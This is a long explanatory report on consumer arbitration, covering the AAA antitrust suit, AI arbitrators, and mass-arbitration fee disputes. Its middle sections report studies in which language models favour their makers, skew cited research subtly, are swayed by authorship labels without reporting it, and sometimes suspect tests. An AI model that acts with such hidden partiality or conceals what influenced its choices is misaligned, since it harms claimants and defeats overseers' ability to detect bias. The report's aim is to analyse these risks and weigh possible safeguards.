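The AAA denies that consumer arbitration is a separate market, arguing that consumers have many formal and informal ways to resolve disputes. It has also argued that the plaintiffs did not come close to showing predatory pricing. In April it asked the judge to reconsider, saying that a ruling against it over the sample clauses on its website would create "massive risks" for millions of contracts, according to Law360's *Stephens v. American Arbitration Association Incorporated*. It has since asked again for dismissal,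 arguing that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

That last argument has some force, because companies write the clauses and can choose another provider, as OpenAI did. But for the same reason, breaking up a monopoly might not help consumers much. Providers compete for the companies that write the contracts, so more competition could give a provider more reason to please those companies. The National Arbitration Forum had competitors, including the AAA.

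The complaint about low prices is more persuasive. Dana's fee is capped at $225 whatever the arbitrator earns, so cheaper arbitrators mainly save the shop money and give it less reason to settle. Low pay may also lead an arbitrator to spend less time on her file.

The comparison between the AAA and JAMS needs more caution because it doesn't adjust for the kind of claim, the size of the company or how many cases settled. JAMS also handles a small share of cases, and these may be quite different from the AAA's. The AAA's alleged 27% is lower than the 35% that Horton and Chandrasekher found for 2009 to 2013, which could mean that consumers are doing worse or that the mix of cases has changed. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from people suing arbitration providers, so they are less reliable than the academic studies. But if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could obtain internal records, not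 available in any published dataset, that show how the AAA assigns arbitrators and what it tells companies.

OpenAI's terms name National Arbitration and Mediation as the arbitration provider. In 2015, Horton and Chandrasekher listed it as one of eight providers publishing case data under the California law. Those records should eventually let outsiders count how often ChatGPT users win. However, Horton and Chandrasekher found gaps and ambiguities in the data from the AAA's rivals, and the law doesn't require providers to say what went wrong in each case.

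## Who chooses the AI model, and can it judge its own maker?

A human arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the companies that supply it. An AI arbitrator has no career to protect, so it removes the cause of the repeat-player effect that worries critics most. But the firms that build and sell the software still need customers, and in consumer arbitration the most important customers are the businesses that write the clauses. At McKinsey, whose AI arm built the AAA's tool, a product director said the project involved "a new sales motion to educate and reach customers". That is ordinary business, but using AI moves the pressure from many arbitrators to one vendor. A vendor that wanted to keep a large client could change the result in thousands of cases without tampering with the model, by adding one line to its instructions about what to do when evidence is missing.

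Horton's *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) argues that companies and arbitration providers have strong financial reasons to automate, because computers don't need hearing rooms, support staff or days to deliberate. The customers whose claims the software would decide have the least say in whether to automate.

Some other causes of the effect would largely remain. A large company can still pay for better lawyers and settle the claims it expects to lose. It should be able to identify those claims more precisely if it can predict an AI's decisions. Settling more of them would lower customers' win rate in the remaining cases, but it could also get some people with good claims paid sooner.

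### Learning a model's leanings in private

Companies that arbitrate frequently tend to know more about human arbitrators than their customers do, and AI could widen this gap. Learning how a person rules takes years of cases, and the person may retire or change. A company can test a model on as many practice cases as it wants. Suttle and Lillis gave identical facts and arguments to 20 models or model settings, because anyone using a model as a decision-maker has to choose from a wide range. A company could run the same kind of test with its own old disputes.

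Suppose a company replays 1,000 past disputes through two models, and the first rules for the company 80% of the time and the second 70%. The sampling error on that ten-point gap is about two points, so the company can be nearly certain the difference is real. If it then faces another 1,000 disputes worth $1,900 each, naming the first model in its contract would save it about 100 losses, or $190,000. Dana has one dispute, so she could learn almost nothing from the same test.

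The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already sells something close to a practice arbitrator, the Resolution Simulator, which it markets for "testing strategies". It takes only commercial and construction disputes, so companies cannot yet use it to study consumer claims. Withholding a consumer version would do little to prevent such study if the AAA disclosed which model it used, because companies could test that model directly.

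*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is mainly about courts that use AI to work out what a contract means where its text is silent. It also predicts "Choice of Model" clauses, which would specify the model, the software around it and how it is prompted, and expects parties to pair them with arbitration clauses. Such a clause seems fine between two businesses that can both run tests, because each would refuse a model that favoured the other, but Dana would accept hers by ticking a box.

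### Awards as teaching material

A model can also pick up a company's advantage from past cases. Horton describes the concern that AI will repeat old injustices because it uses old data to decide new cases. In arbitration, this could happen even if every past award was fair, because awards leave out claims that settled.

Suppose customers deserve to win half of all claims against a certain lender. The lender settles most of the strong ones, so customers win only 30% of the cases that go to an award. A model trained on those awards will learn that this lender's customers usually lose, and may then be too sceptical of a strong claim the lender refuses to settle. Deleting the lender's name would help a little, but the wording of its contract and the type of debt could still identify the lender.

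This matters less for the AAA's current tool, because the construction awards behind it mostly come from disputes between businesses. A consumer version built the same way would draw on awards in which customers did much worse against the companies that arbitrated most often. If the AAA later added AI-drafted awards to the collection, each version would also learn the previous version's mistakes.

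### When the respondent made the arbitrator

An AI arbitrator hearing a claim against an AI company may run on that company's own model, a conflict of interest that a dispute about a laptop's return date would not normally have. If OpenAI's users ever had to bring their claims before an AI, for example, the model could be OpenAI's. The model could also come from another company with a stake in the result. Google was a defendant alongside Character Technologies in the suits over Character.AI, so a Google model would have been an odd choice to decide them.

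A rival's model could still be biased toward the respondent, even though the rival might want the respondent to lose, because AI companies share some interests. A ruling that chatbots are products, or that a developer must pay for what its agent buys, would be expensive for all of them if other arbitrators followed it.

The conflict can also arise in Dana's case, because the shop's chatbot may run on the same model as the arbitrator. The arbitrator would then have to decide whether a customer could reasonably rely on words that its own model had written.

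A human arbitrator with a similar tie to one side would have to disclose it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), parties will always know who their arbitrator is. But "arbitrator" here means the human who signs, and the document doesn't name the language model that writes the draft.

### Do models favour their own answers?

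Researchers have studied this question mostly because developers use language models to grade other models. Early studies found that models acting as judges preferred their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pointed out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and proposed comparing its scores with those of an independent reference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a stricter control. They measured how often a model voted for its own wrong or inferior answer, then how often it voted for an equally bad answer to the same question from another model. Only the difference counts as favouring itself, since a confused judge would vote for both. The control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that four earlier studies had found. But on one set of open-ended questions, the remaining self-preference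 was about zero for the smallest Qwen models, which Alibaba makes, and 11.9 percentage points for the largest one tested.

Labels have a clearer effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list, then rate their own and each other's choices out of seven. When the models didn't know who had made a choice, they showed no preference for their own once the researchers accounted for quality. They rated a choice about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

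Two other recent tests gave different results. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, found that most AI judges favoured answers from their own model family more than humans and unrelated judges did. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a panel of three models to label the behaviour of AI agents as safe or unsafe. Replacing whichever judge shared a developer with the agent changed the share of safe labels by at most two points, which could easily be chance.

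On this evidence, a model that reads its own chatbot's words in Dana's case probably wouldn't recognise and favour them much. It might if the file identified the model that wrote them, as files in disputes about AI products usually will.

### Do models favour their makers?

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. The study gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked questions such as whether the story was fair or whether a customer should cancel a subscription. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company. The study then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated bad news about their own maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker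 and always condemned every other company.

| Developer | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically very strong, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. Finke and Casper can't say whether the four companies intended the partiality, caused it by accident, or neither. The four companies' newest models were the least partial, which is encouraging unless they had only become better at noticing tests. Two Claude models suggested in at least 23 answers that someone might be testing them.

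Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar pattern with subtler questions. In one test, a user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their maker, than when the user already worked there. For example, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues describe the effects as small. They developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may overstate its bias compared with the other models.

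The job-offer test is the most worrying for arbitration, because a biased award would probably look like the answers in that test. The model was biased in which papers it chose and how it described them, and this showed only when Betley and colleagues compared many answers. A human arbitrator checking one draft award for false citations would probably miss a similar bias.

Finke and Casper report a more reassuring result in their appendix. They checked whether the models that scored the answers were more lenient when the story concerned their own maker, and found no sign of it. Those models applied a written scoring guide to a text, which is closer to an arbitrator's work than giving an opinion on the news. But an arbitrator also has to decide how bad the company's conduct was, and none of these experiments used legal disputes.

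A model's ordinary leanings probably affect its decisions more than loyalty to its maker does. When the Kleros researchers switched from one version of Claude to the next, 11 of 99 decisions changed, and neither version had any known tie to the company in those disputes. But even if loyalty never changed a result, someone who lost a claim against OpenAI before an OpenAI model would have an obvious reason to reject the award. An arbitration provider can easily avoid that by using another company's model.

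### Remedies and their weak points

The Kleros team, writing for Wolters Kluwer, proposes adapting the safeguards arbitration already uses for human arbitrators, including approved lists, disclosure, challenges and panels. Each adapted safeguard has a weakness that the human version lacks or has to a lesser degree.

An approved list would keep out models that fail basic tests. But if the provider maintaining the list gets its business from companies, it has a reason to include models they like. A company could also still choose the model on the list most likely to rule in its favor.

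Disclosing the model and its version would let outsiders study it, but disclosure alone could make things worse for customers. A company that knows the model can run a thousand tests on it, while Dana can only look it up. Disclosure would help her more if the provider also published how often the model finds for customers in each kind of claim, and the model's instructions, which can affect results as much as the choice of model.

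Challenges are harder to design. A party can challenge a human arbitrator by pointing to a fact, such as a past job with the respondent. Finke and Casper stress that the bias they found is invisible in normal use and shows up only in large statistical tests, so a single claimant could almost never prove it from one case file. Waiting until after the award is no better, since Best Lawyers notes that the narrow grounds for overturning awards seem poorly suited to challenging an AI's underlying model. A successful challenge would also cast doubt on every other award the model had helped to make, giving the provider a strong reason to resist. It would be simpler to automatically exclude models made by the respondent or its close business partners, and let consumer groups use statistics to challenge the rest.

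A panel of models from several developers would reduce any one maker's influence, but models share many errors, which limits what a panel can fix. They may also share attitudes. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening job candidates favoured those who expressed trust in AI over sceptics. If that carried over to disputes, someone who told the arbitrator that they had never trusted chatbots could be at a disadvantage before the whole panel.

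Testing models publicly before use would catch some of this, but how well it works depends on who pays the tester. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that private evaluators who also do business with developers have a conflict of interest, and suggests that they publicly disclose their financial ties. Developers could also tune their models to published test cases, so a provider could publish the results and a sample of the cases, and keep the rest secret.

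Hiding the companies' names is easier than any of these. Betley and colleagues had AI agents pick the best of several answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose maths proofs labelled as the work of Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, 37% of the time and proofs labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time. It never reported that the labels had influenced its choices. In a separate set of general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. Telling them to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment removed it for Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex. So the provider should remove the names instead of asking the model to be fair. In disputes about well-known AI products, though, the facts will often identify the company.

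### One claim, three models, one strike each

Letting each side reject a model seems an obvious solution, and it works badly if only one side has done the testing. Take the user whose AI agent bought four nonrefundable tickets instead of one refundable one, and suppose he brings a claim against the company that built it. The provider offers three models with invented names:

- Alder, which the respondent makes, finds for users in 34% of claims like this one. Against its own maker, the figure drops to 31%.
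- Birch, which a rival makes, finds for users in 40%.
- Cedar, which comes from a firm that resells the respondent's software, finds for users in 28%.

The user knows only that the respondent company makes Alder, so he strikes it. The company has tested all three models and strikes Birch. Cedar decides the case, and the user has a 28% chance of winning.

If he had seen the figures, he would have struck Cedar. The company would still have struck Birch, leaving Alder, the company's own model. His chance would then have been 31%, higher than with Cedar, which looked independent. The table compares this with other ways of choosing a model.

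| How the provider selects the model | User's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One strike each, only the company knows the figures | 28% |
| One strike each, both sides know the figures | 31% |
| Random draw from all three | 33% |
| Exclude Alder, then draw at random from the other two | 34% |
| Majority vote of all three | 31% |

The majority figure is based on the assumption that the models rank claims in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. In that case, the middle model's vote always decides the outcome, and here the middle model belongs to the respondent.

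A higher percentage isn't necessarily fairer, since the example doesn't specify how many users deserve to win. But the company's private testing lowers the users' percentage by six points compared with a random draw between the two outside models, and the company can use that testing because it has a strike. Excluding conflicted models and drawing at random from the rest would give the company no choice of model. It would still know which model had been drawn, and could decide whether to settle accordingly. If the exclusion also covered resellers, only Birch would be left, so the list would need more than three models for there to be a draw.

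### Freezing a version or updating it

A provider that has chosen a model fairly must still decide whether to switch when a new version comes out. Keeping the old version gives two customers with the same claim the same arbitrator, even if one files a year later. It also prevents the developer's unrelated changes from making the arbitrator stricter or more lenient with customers. But the old version keeps its errors and any weaknesses that parties learn to exploit, and companies have longer to study it.

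The provider may be unable to keep the old version. *Generative Gap Filling* asks what should happen to a clause that names a model if the developer replaces the model. A provider could avoid the problem by using a model with published weights, the numbers that define it, because nobody can withdraw a copy the provider already holds.

Updating the model causes trouble because a new version changes many things at once. Suppose a provider reruns 1,000 old disputes and finds that the new version corrects 30 clear mistakes, such as misread dates, but also changes 50 results that experienced arbitrators consider defensible either way, 45 of them in the company's favour. Adopting it would fix the mistakes but quietly make the system harder on customers, while rejecting it would leave 30 wrong results in every 1,000 claims. It would probably be better to keep the old version, add a separate check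 on dates, and publish both sets of results before deciding whether to replace the model.

The provider will eventually have to replace the model, so the rules need to say which version decides a pending claim. If that depends on the filing date, a company that knows the next version will be stricter with claims has a reason to drag out the talks that its contract requires before filing, which last 60 days under OpenAI's terms. The date when the customer first sends notice of the dispute would be harder for the company to manipulate.

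## What happened when thousands of people filed arbitration claims at once?

Companies do well in arbitration partly because they face their customers one at a time. Around 2018, lawyers for workers and consumers began to use this against companies by filing thousands of individual claims at once, a tactic known as mass arbitration.

Mass arbitration grew out of two Supreme Court decisions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the court held that states could not stop companies from banning class actions in their arbitration clauses. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), it upheld similar bans in employment contracts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in dissent that bringing an individual claim would often cost far more than a person could recover. For several years after 2011, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision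 in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), claimants' lawyers saw no practical way to bring large numbers of small claims.

The providers' fee schedules gave them one. Providers charge a fee for each case, and the company pays most of it so that individuals can afford to file. The shop in Dana's case would pay $2,975 in fees over a $1,900 laptop. For 5,000 such cases, it would owe almost $15 million, even if it won every one.

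Lawyers found clients through online advertising. They began with wage claims and later moved to privacy laws, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), written by a law firm that defends companies. Privacy laws suit mass arbitration because they often set a fixed sum for each violation, so nobody has to prove a loss, and because the same website may have treated thousands of people identically. The class action over what people typed into ChatGPT is a claim of this type, and it would be an obvious candidate for mass arbitration if the court enforces OpenAI's terms.

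### DoorDash and Uber

In August and September 2019, lawyers filed demands with the AAA for 6,250 DoorDash couriers who said the company should have treated them as employees. The AAA charged each courier $300 and DoorDash $1,900 per case, according to Judge William Alsup's order. The couriers paid over $1.2 million. DoorDash owed about $12 million but did not pay. It said it would rather settle the dispute through a class action, which its own contract had banned.

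In February 2020 Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers, at a cost of $9.5 million in fees. He told the company's lawyers that paying was "what you bargained to do", according to Courthouse News. He called DoorDash's sudden support for class actions hypocrisy in his written order, which Quartz quotes.

Uber had already settled a similar dispute in 2019, when it agreed to pay more than $146 million to over 60,000 drivers, according to Franklen's *Uber sues AAA to block $100 million fees in politically motivated arbitration* (2021). That is roughly $2,400 a driver.

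The next group of claims against Uber looked much weaker. In 2020 Uber Eats stopped charging delivery fees on orders from Black-owned restaurants. A law firm then filed more than 31,000 demands alleging racial discrimination on behalf of customers who had paid the fee on orders from other restaurants. The AAA's charges would have totaled more than $91 million, or about $2,900 a claim, according to Carlton Fields' *$91M in AAA Filing Fees*. Uber sued the AAA over an early invoice of $10 million for 7,771 of the cases.

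Uber lost in the New York Supreme Court and again on appeal. According to *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. American Arbitration Association, Inc* (2021), the AAA had strongly recommended that the two sides agree on a more efficient procedure, but departing from one-by-one decisions required written consent from both. The claimants' lawyers had little reason to give it. The appeals court held that the fees followed directly from Uber's "business decision to preclude class, collective, or representative claims" (quoted in FedArb, 2024).

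This answer is hard to fault as a matter of contract, but Uber would have owed the same $91 million whether or not the discrimination claims had merit.

Some companies decided that court was preferable and now send customers' disputes there. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after lawyers had brought about 75,000 demands over recordings made by its Alexa voice assistant. Valve, the games company in the dispute over an arbitrator's use of ChatGPT, dropped its clause in September 2024 while facing mass claims over its prices.

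### Flat fees and a process arbitrator

Arbitration providers also had a reason to act, since companies write the clauses that send them cases. The AAA now has separate rules for 25 or more similar consumer or employment demands filed by coordinated lawyers, and JAMS has its own procedures for 75 or more.

The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a flat initial fee of $3,125 for the claimants together and $8,125 for the company, however many people file. The association then appoints a process arbitrator, whom the company pays by the hour, to settle preliminary disputes such as which version of the contract applies and whether the claimants took the steps it requires before filing. Fees for each case start only when the surviving claims go to individual arbitrators.

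These fees also fall as the number of cases rises. At the old rate, DoorDash owed about $12 million before anyone looked at the couriers' claims. On today's consumer schedule, a company would pay $8,125 to have a process arbitrator examine 6,250 claims, and $1 million if all of them went ahead.

That removes most of the early pressure, which came from lawyers presenting a huge bill for claims nobody had checked. Much of the pressure returns later, because the company owes at least $450 per case to appoint an arbitrator and another $600 per case once the AAA schedules a hearing or sets a date for final documents. For 6,250 cases, those two charges total about $6.6 million, not including the arbitrators' pay.

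### Ticketmaster's new arbitration provider

Ticketmaster moved its customers to a different arbitration provider. One group of ticket buyers had accused it and its parent, Live Nation, of anticompetitive practices, and it was already trying to send them to individual arbitration. The two companies foresaw that if they succeeded, they would face thousands of parallel claims. On 21 June 2021 they became the first subscribers of New Era ADR, a provider founded the year before, which described its purpose as protecting clients against the risk of mass arbitration. New Era published its rules for mass claims the same day, and eleven days later Ticketmaster changed its website terms to require those rules.

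When other ticket buyers brought a class action in 2022, Ticketmaster asked the court to send them to New Era. The trial judge refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in October 2024. California law lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that is "unconscionable", meaning unfair both in how the parties came to agree and in its terms. The stronger the evidence of one kind of unfairness, the less a court needs of the other.

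The Ninth Circuit found extreme procedural unconscionability, meaning unfairness in how customers came to be bound by the contract. Ticketmaster was the exclusive seller for almost all concerts at large venues, so a fan who disliked its terms had little chance of buying elsewhere. Ticketmaster could change the terms without notice, even for tickets people had already bought. Browsing the site counted as agreement, and customers often had to return to the site to use their tickets. The terms provided for "individual arbitration", but New Era's rules provided for something else. The judges called those rules close to unintelligible and noted that the company's own experienced lawyer had struggled to explain them.

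They then identified four unfair features in the rules themselves.

1. **Test cases that bound strangers.** New Era grouped cases that shared issues, and one arbitrator decided three of them, known as bellwethers. Those decisions became precedent for everyone else in the group, including people who filed later. The other customers had no notice of the three cases, no chance to take part and no right to leave the group beforehand. The decisions were confidential, so a customer might first learn of one when Ticketmaster used it against them. Ticketmaster, as a party to all three, had the full record.
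2. **Little room to prove a claim.** Customers had no right to obtain documents from the company. A complaint could be ten pages long, the evidence and opening arguments together had to fit in ten files, and closing arguments could run to 15,000 characters, or about five pages. In the appeal, Ticketmaster's side used about 110,000 characters to argue only about who should decide the dispute.
3. **An appeal for one side.** A party could appeal an order that required it to change its conduct, but nobody could appeal a refusal to make such an order. Customers ask for these orders and companies resist them, so in practice only Ticketmaster could appeal.
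4. **Control over the arbitrator.** New Era could replace an arbitrator at its own discretion and override a customer's objection. Each side could reject an arbitrator, whereas California law gives that right to each party.

The court refused to remove the unfair terms and enforce the rest because the unfairness ran through the whole agreement. As a second reason, the court said that the Federal Arbitration Act protects arbitration as Congress understood it in 1925, between two parties, and that New Era's system did not fit that description. California's rule against class-action bans in small consumer disputes, which *Concepcion* had overridden, therefore applied. Mensch reports in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment* that the Supreme Court left the decision in place in October 2025.

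The majority did not decide whether New Era was biased. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who agreed with the result, thought the bias was obvious. Ticketmaster and Live Nation had provided nearly all of New Era's revenue in its first year, and their lawyers had worked closely with it on the rules. New Era's arbitrator would have had to decide whether those rules were lawful, and ruling that they were not would have destroyed the company and the arbitrator's career.

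Two of the four features could easily reappear in AI arbitration. The AAA's AI process for businesses already has no stage for obtaining documents. An AI arbitrator's early awards could also work much like bellwethers. If the same model with the same instructions decides a thousand similar claims, the company can learn from the first few awards how the rest will probably go, while later claimants won't have seen those awards. Each claimant would at least have their own file considered, which is an important difference if the details in it can change the result.

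### Which ways of grouping claims survive

Courts have not rejected grouping claims in general. The Ninth Circuit's *Jones v. Starz Entertainment, LLC* (2025), decided four months after *Heckman*, began when one law firm filed 100,978 identical demands alleging that the streaming service Starz had told companies like Meta and Google what its customers watched. The firm then pursued 7,300 of them. At $1,750 a case, Starz would have owed $12,775,000 to begin those cases.

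JAMS instead combined all 7,300 claims before one arbitrator, under a rule that lets it join cases with common issues. The claimants' law firm disqualified the arbitrator in a single email on behalf of 7,213 clients, then disqualified each replacement, so the case stalled. One claimant, Kiana Jones, asked a court to order an individual arbitration. She lost because Starz had never refused to arbitrate and its terms had adopted the JAMS rules. Each claimant kept a separate claim in the combined case, and none was bound by another claimant's arguments.

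The judges doubted that the claimants wanted a decision. JAMS had pointed out that a state court could appoint an arbitrator, which would probably have ended the cycle, but Jones never asked a court to do so. The judges thought the tactic was meant to run up costs until Starz gave in. The claimants' firm, Keller Postman, also represented the ticket buyers in *Heckman*, where it fought to stay out of arbitration. Companies and claimants' lawyers both seem to prefer whichever procedure costs the other side more.

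Batching, in which one arbitrator decides each group of claims together, has had mixed results. Mondaq's *Federal Court Enforces Mass Arbitration Terms* describes a ruling in favour of the shopping site Temu, whose contract has the AAA handle similar claims in batches of 100. The judge read *Heckman* as a decision about bellwethers, as lawyers for the US Chamber of Commerce had argued courts should in the Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024).

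But in *Pandolfi v. AviaGames, Inc* (2025), a non-precedential ruling, the Ninth Circuit found a mobile-game company's batching clause unfair in itself. The clause could cause long delays before an arbitrator decided whether it was valid. These delays could discourage players from filing claims, and would fall on them rather than the company.

Timing may explain the difference, because Temu's batches run at the same time. If 20 batches ran one after another and each took three months, the last group would wait five years. Judges have also considered delay in bellwether clauses. The National Law Review reports that one court upheld a clause that let claimants leave arbitration once a mass filing began, while another criticised a clause with no remedy for unreasonable delay.

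Another problem with OpenAI's batches of up to 50 is that no two chatbot conversations are the same. A batch would suit people whose data went to the same third party but would work very badly for people with psychological injuries.

### When the company does not pay

Fee pressure works only if somebody can make the company pay, and federal appeals courts have made that much harder since the DoorDash order. In one case, 35,651 consumers filed privacy claims against Samsung with the AAA, which billed the company $4,125,000. Samsung declined to pay. The AAA offered to let the consumers advance the money, and when they also declined, it closed the cases. A judge ordered Samsung to pay, but the Seventh Circuit reversed the order in July 2024, according to Inside Class Actions' *Seventh Circuit Reverses Order Compelling Payment of Mass Arbitration Fees* (2024). The parties had agreed to the AAA's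 rules, which allowed it to close unpaid cases.

The Second Circuit's *Frazier v. X Corp* (2025) reached a similar result for people who had lost their jobs at Twitter, now X. Thousands of them filed claims with JAMS, as their contracts required. Months later the company objected to paying most of the fees, and JAMS would not appoint arbitrators without the money. One former employee advanced $5,000 to get an arbitrator, who ruled that Twitter had to pay. Twitter replied that this ruling covered only his case. The appeals court held that once arbitration is under way, it is up to the arbitrator or the provider to deal with a refusal to pay fees, and a federal court can't order payment to enforce the agreement to arbitrate.

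A company that makes people give up the right to sue may then refuse to pay its share of the arbitration fees. The claimant can pay that share and try to recover it in the award, which is unrealistic for a $1,900 claim. Or the provider can close the case, after which the claimant may be able to sue, perhaps years after the dispute began.

Two things still discourage companies from withholding arbitration fees. The AAA may refuse to handle a company's future consumer cases, although the company can then choose another provider. Under California law, a company that pays late can also lose its right to arbitrate. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2025 but softened it. According to Law360's *Courts Weigh Arb. Fee Fights 1 Year After Top Calif. Ruling*, an innocent delay no longer sends a wage claim back to court. The company may have to show that the delay was neither wilful nor grossly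 negligent.

### How the cases end

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received about 280,000 individual demands in mass arbitrations in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition*. The number of mass arbitrations hardly changed, from 92 to 88. A single employment case of about 30,000 demands accounts for nearly all the fall in employment demands. The new fee schedule probably isn't the main cause of the overall drop, because it took effect in January 2024, at the start of the year with more demands. Some claims may have gone to other providers or settled before filing.

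The outcomes of the claims are more informative than their number. The table covers consumer cases that got past the process arbitrator and then closed, of which there were 6,360 in 2025.

| How consumer cases in mass arbitrations ended | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 59% | 72% |
| Withdrawn | 10% | 21% |
| Dismissed on the merits | about 30% | under 1% |
| Decided by an award | 1% | under 1% |

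In 2025, fewer than 64 of the 6,360 mass arbitration cases (less than 1%) ended in an award, compared with about 14% of consumer cases that people file on their own. About 4,580 settled, 96% of them before the AAA appointed anyone to decide them. The AAA suggests that process arbitrators' rulings may help the parties agree, or that parties settle to avoid the cost of appointing arbitrators.

These figures have two possible explanations. Companies may be paying people they wronged, or they may be paying to avoid fees on claims that would have failed. Settlement amounts would help distinguish the two, but the AAA doesn't publish them. The few awards are not much of a guide, though consumers who won one in 2024 received $10,131 on average.

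Employment cases look more like ordinary arbitration. About 7% of those that closed in 2025 ended in an award, probably because each claim is worth more and the groups are usually smaller.

### A thousand laptops

Suppose 1,000 customers have the same complaint as Dana, each for $1,900, and one law firm files all their claims with the AAA. The table uses the current fee schedule and assumes that the AAA appoints the arbitrators directly and that each case takes four hours.

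| Stage | Claimants pay | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered filing fees | $100,000 | $287,500 |
| Appointing the arbitrators | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Final fee | $0 | $600,000 |
| Arbitrators' time | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $2,537,500 |

For each of the first 500 cases, the claimant pays a $125 filing fee and the company pays $325. For each case after that, the claimant pays $75 and the company pays $250. The shop pays more in total than the $1.9 million that all the laptops cost.

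Under OpenAI's terms, the same 1,000 claims would make 20 batches of 50. OpenAI uses NAM, whose prices may differ, but the AAA's charges for a single consumer case allow a rough estimate. At $1,775 a batch, the company's administrative fees would be $35,500, down from $1,337,500. If each arbitrator spent 40 hours on a batch, their pay would add $240,000, for a total of $275,500.

Most of that saving doesn't hurt the claimants, because it comes from removing 980 sets of paperwork. The rest comes from cutting the arbitrator's time from four hours per person to 48 minutes. That is plenty if the 50 claims are the same, but if they differ, the arbitrator will either miss some of the differences or have to spend longer.

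### What cheap decisions would change

An AI arbitrator could in principle decide each claim separately for less than a batch costs. Suppose it charged the shop $25 a claim, an invented price but not an absurd one for software that reads a short file. The table shows what the shop would pay to fight all 1,000 claims to the end if none has merit, and if half win $1,900 each.

| Who decides | No good claims | Half the claims win |
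|---|---|---|
| A human, one claim at a time | $2,537,500 | $3,487,500 |
| A human, in batches of 50 | $275,500 | $1,225,500 |
| An AI, one claim at a time | $25,000 | $975,000 |

With individual human arbitrators, the shop's cost is only 37% higher if half the claims are good than if none are. It has a strong reason to settle either way, and the amount it will pay depends mainly on the fees. With AI decisions, the shop would pay 39 times as much if half the claims were good as if none were, so it would have no reason to pay for bad claims. It also could no longer escape good claims by refusing to fund the hearing, because the claimants' lawyers could afford to advance the $25,000.

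Far more claims would therefore probably get a decision, which would please Uber and might please many of the people whose claims now end in withdrawal. The larger number of awards could also show whether mass claims are mostly sound, which fewer than 64 awards a year cannot.

Claimants with valid but small claims would do worse. If OpenAI's liability cap applied, 1,000 ChatGPT subscribers could win at most $240 each. If half of them won, the awards would total up to $120,000, and a lawyer on a one-third share would get up to $40,000 for finding, signing up and representing 1,000 people. No lawyer would take that on unless the work were almost entirely automated. Such cases are worth bringing now because companies want to avoid the arbitration fees.

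### Claims that software writes

Preparing arbitration demands may well become automatic. Law firms could already copy one demand 100,978 times, so writing was never the main limit on mass filing. AI adds the ability to tailor each one. It could read a customer's chat history, find and quote the false answer, and work out the loss. Such demands would be better evidence than identical forms and harder to dismiss or combine as a group.

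People could also file without a law firm. The AAA's mass rules apply only when claimants have coordinated representation, and OpenAI's batching requires them to have the same or similar lawyers. If 1,000 customers each asked a chatbot to draft a claim against the shop, their cases might count as 1,000 ordinary ones. At $2,975 each, the shop would owe almost $3 million, more than in the mass arbitration above. Until decisions become cheap, AI-written claims could increase the pressure on companies and give them a strong motive to demand an AI arbitrator.

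False claims would multiply as well. *Consumer Law Recent Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the Samsung case had already prompted criticism of how truthful the mass claims were. Software can invent a plausible purchase and grievance in seconds, and an arbitrator that decides on documents alone will accept some of the false claims. If it wrongly accepted 3% of false $1,900 claims, each would be worth $57 on average to whoever filed it. Filing them would be profitable with a $20 fee but not with a $100 fee. Dana would still gladly pay $100, but someone with a $30 complaint, like the one in *Concepcion*, would not. Any fee high enough to stop the fraud would therefore also stop the small claims that class actions used to cover. Checking each claim against the company's sales records would work better, as long as someone other than the company did it.

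### Whether that would be fairer

Companies would mostly welcome the change. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Proposed AAA Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025), business groups call many mass arbitrations abusive and ask the AAA to stop charging fees per case in them. According to the National Law Review article, the tactic extracts settlements for claims without merit. On this view, arbitration was supposed to offer a cheap decision on every claim, and only lawyers who profit from the fees would miss the old system. The Uber Eats and Starz cases support this view.

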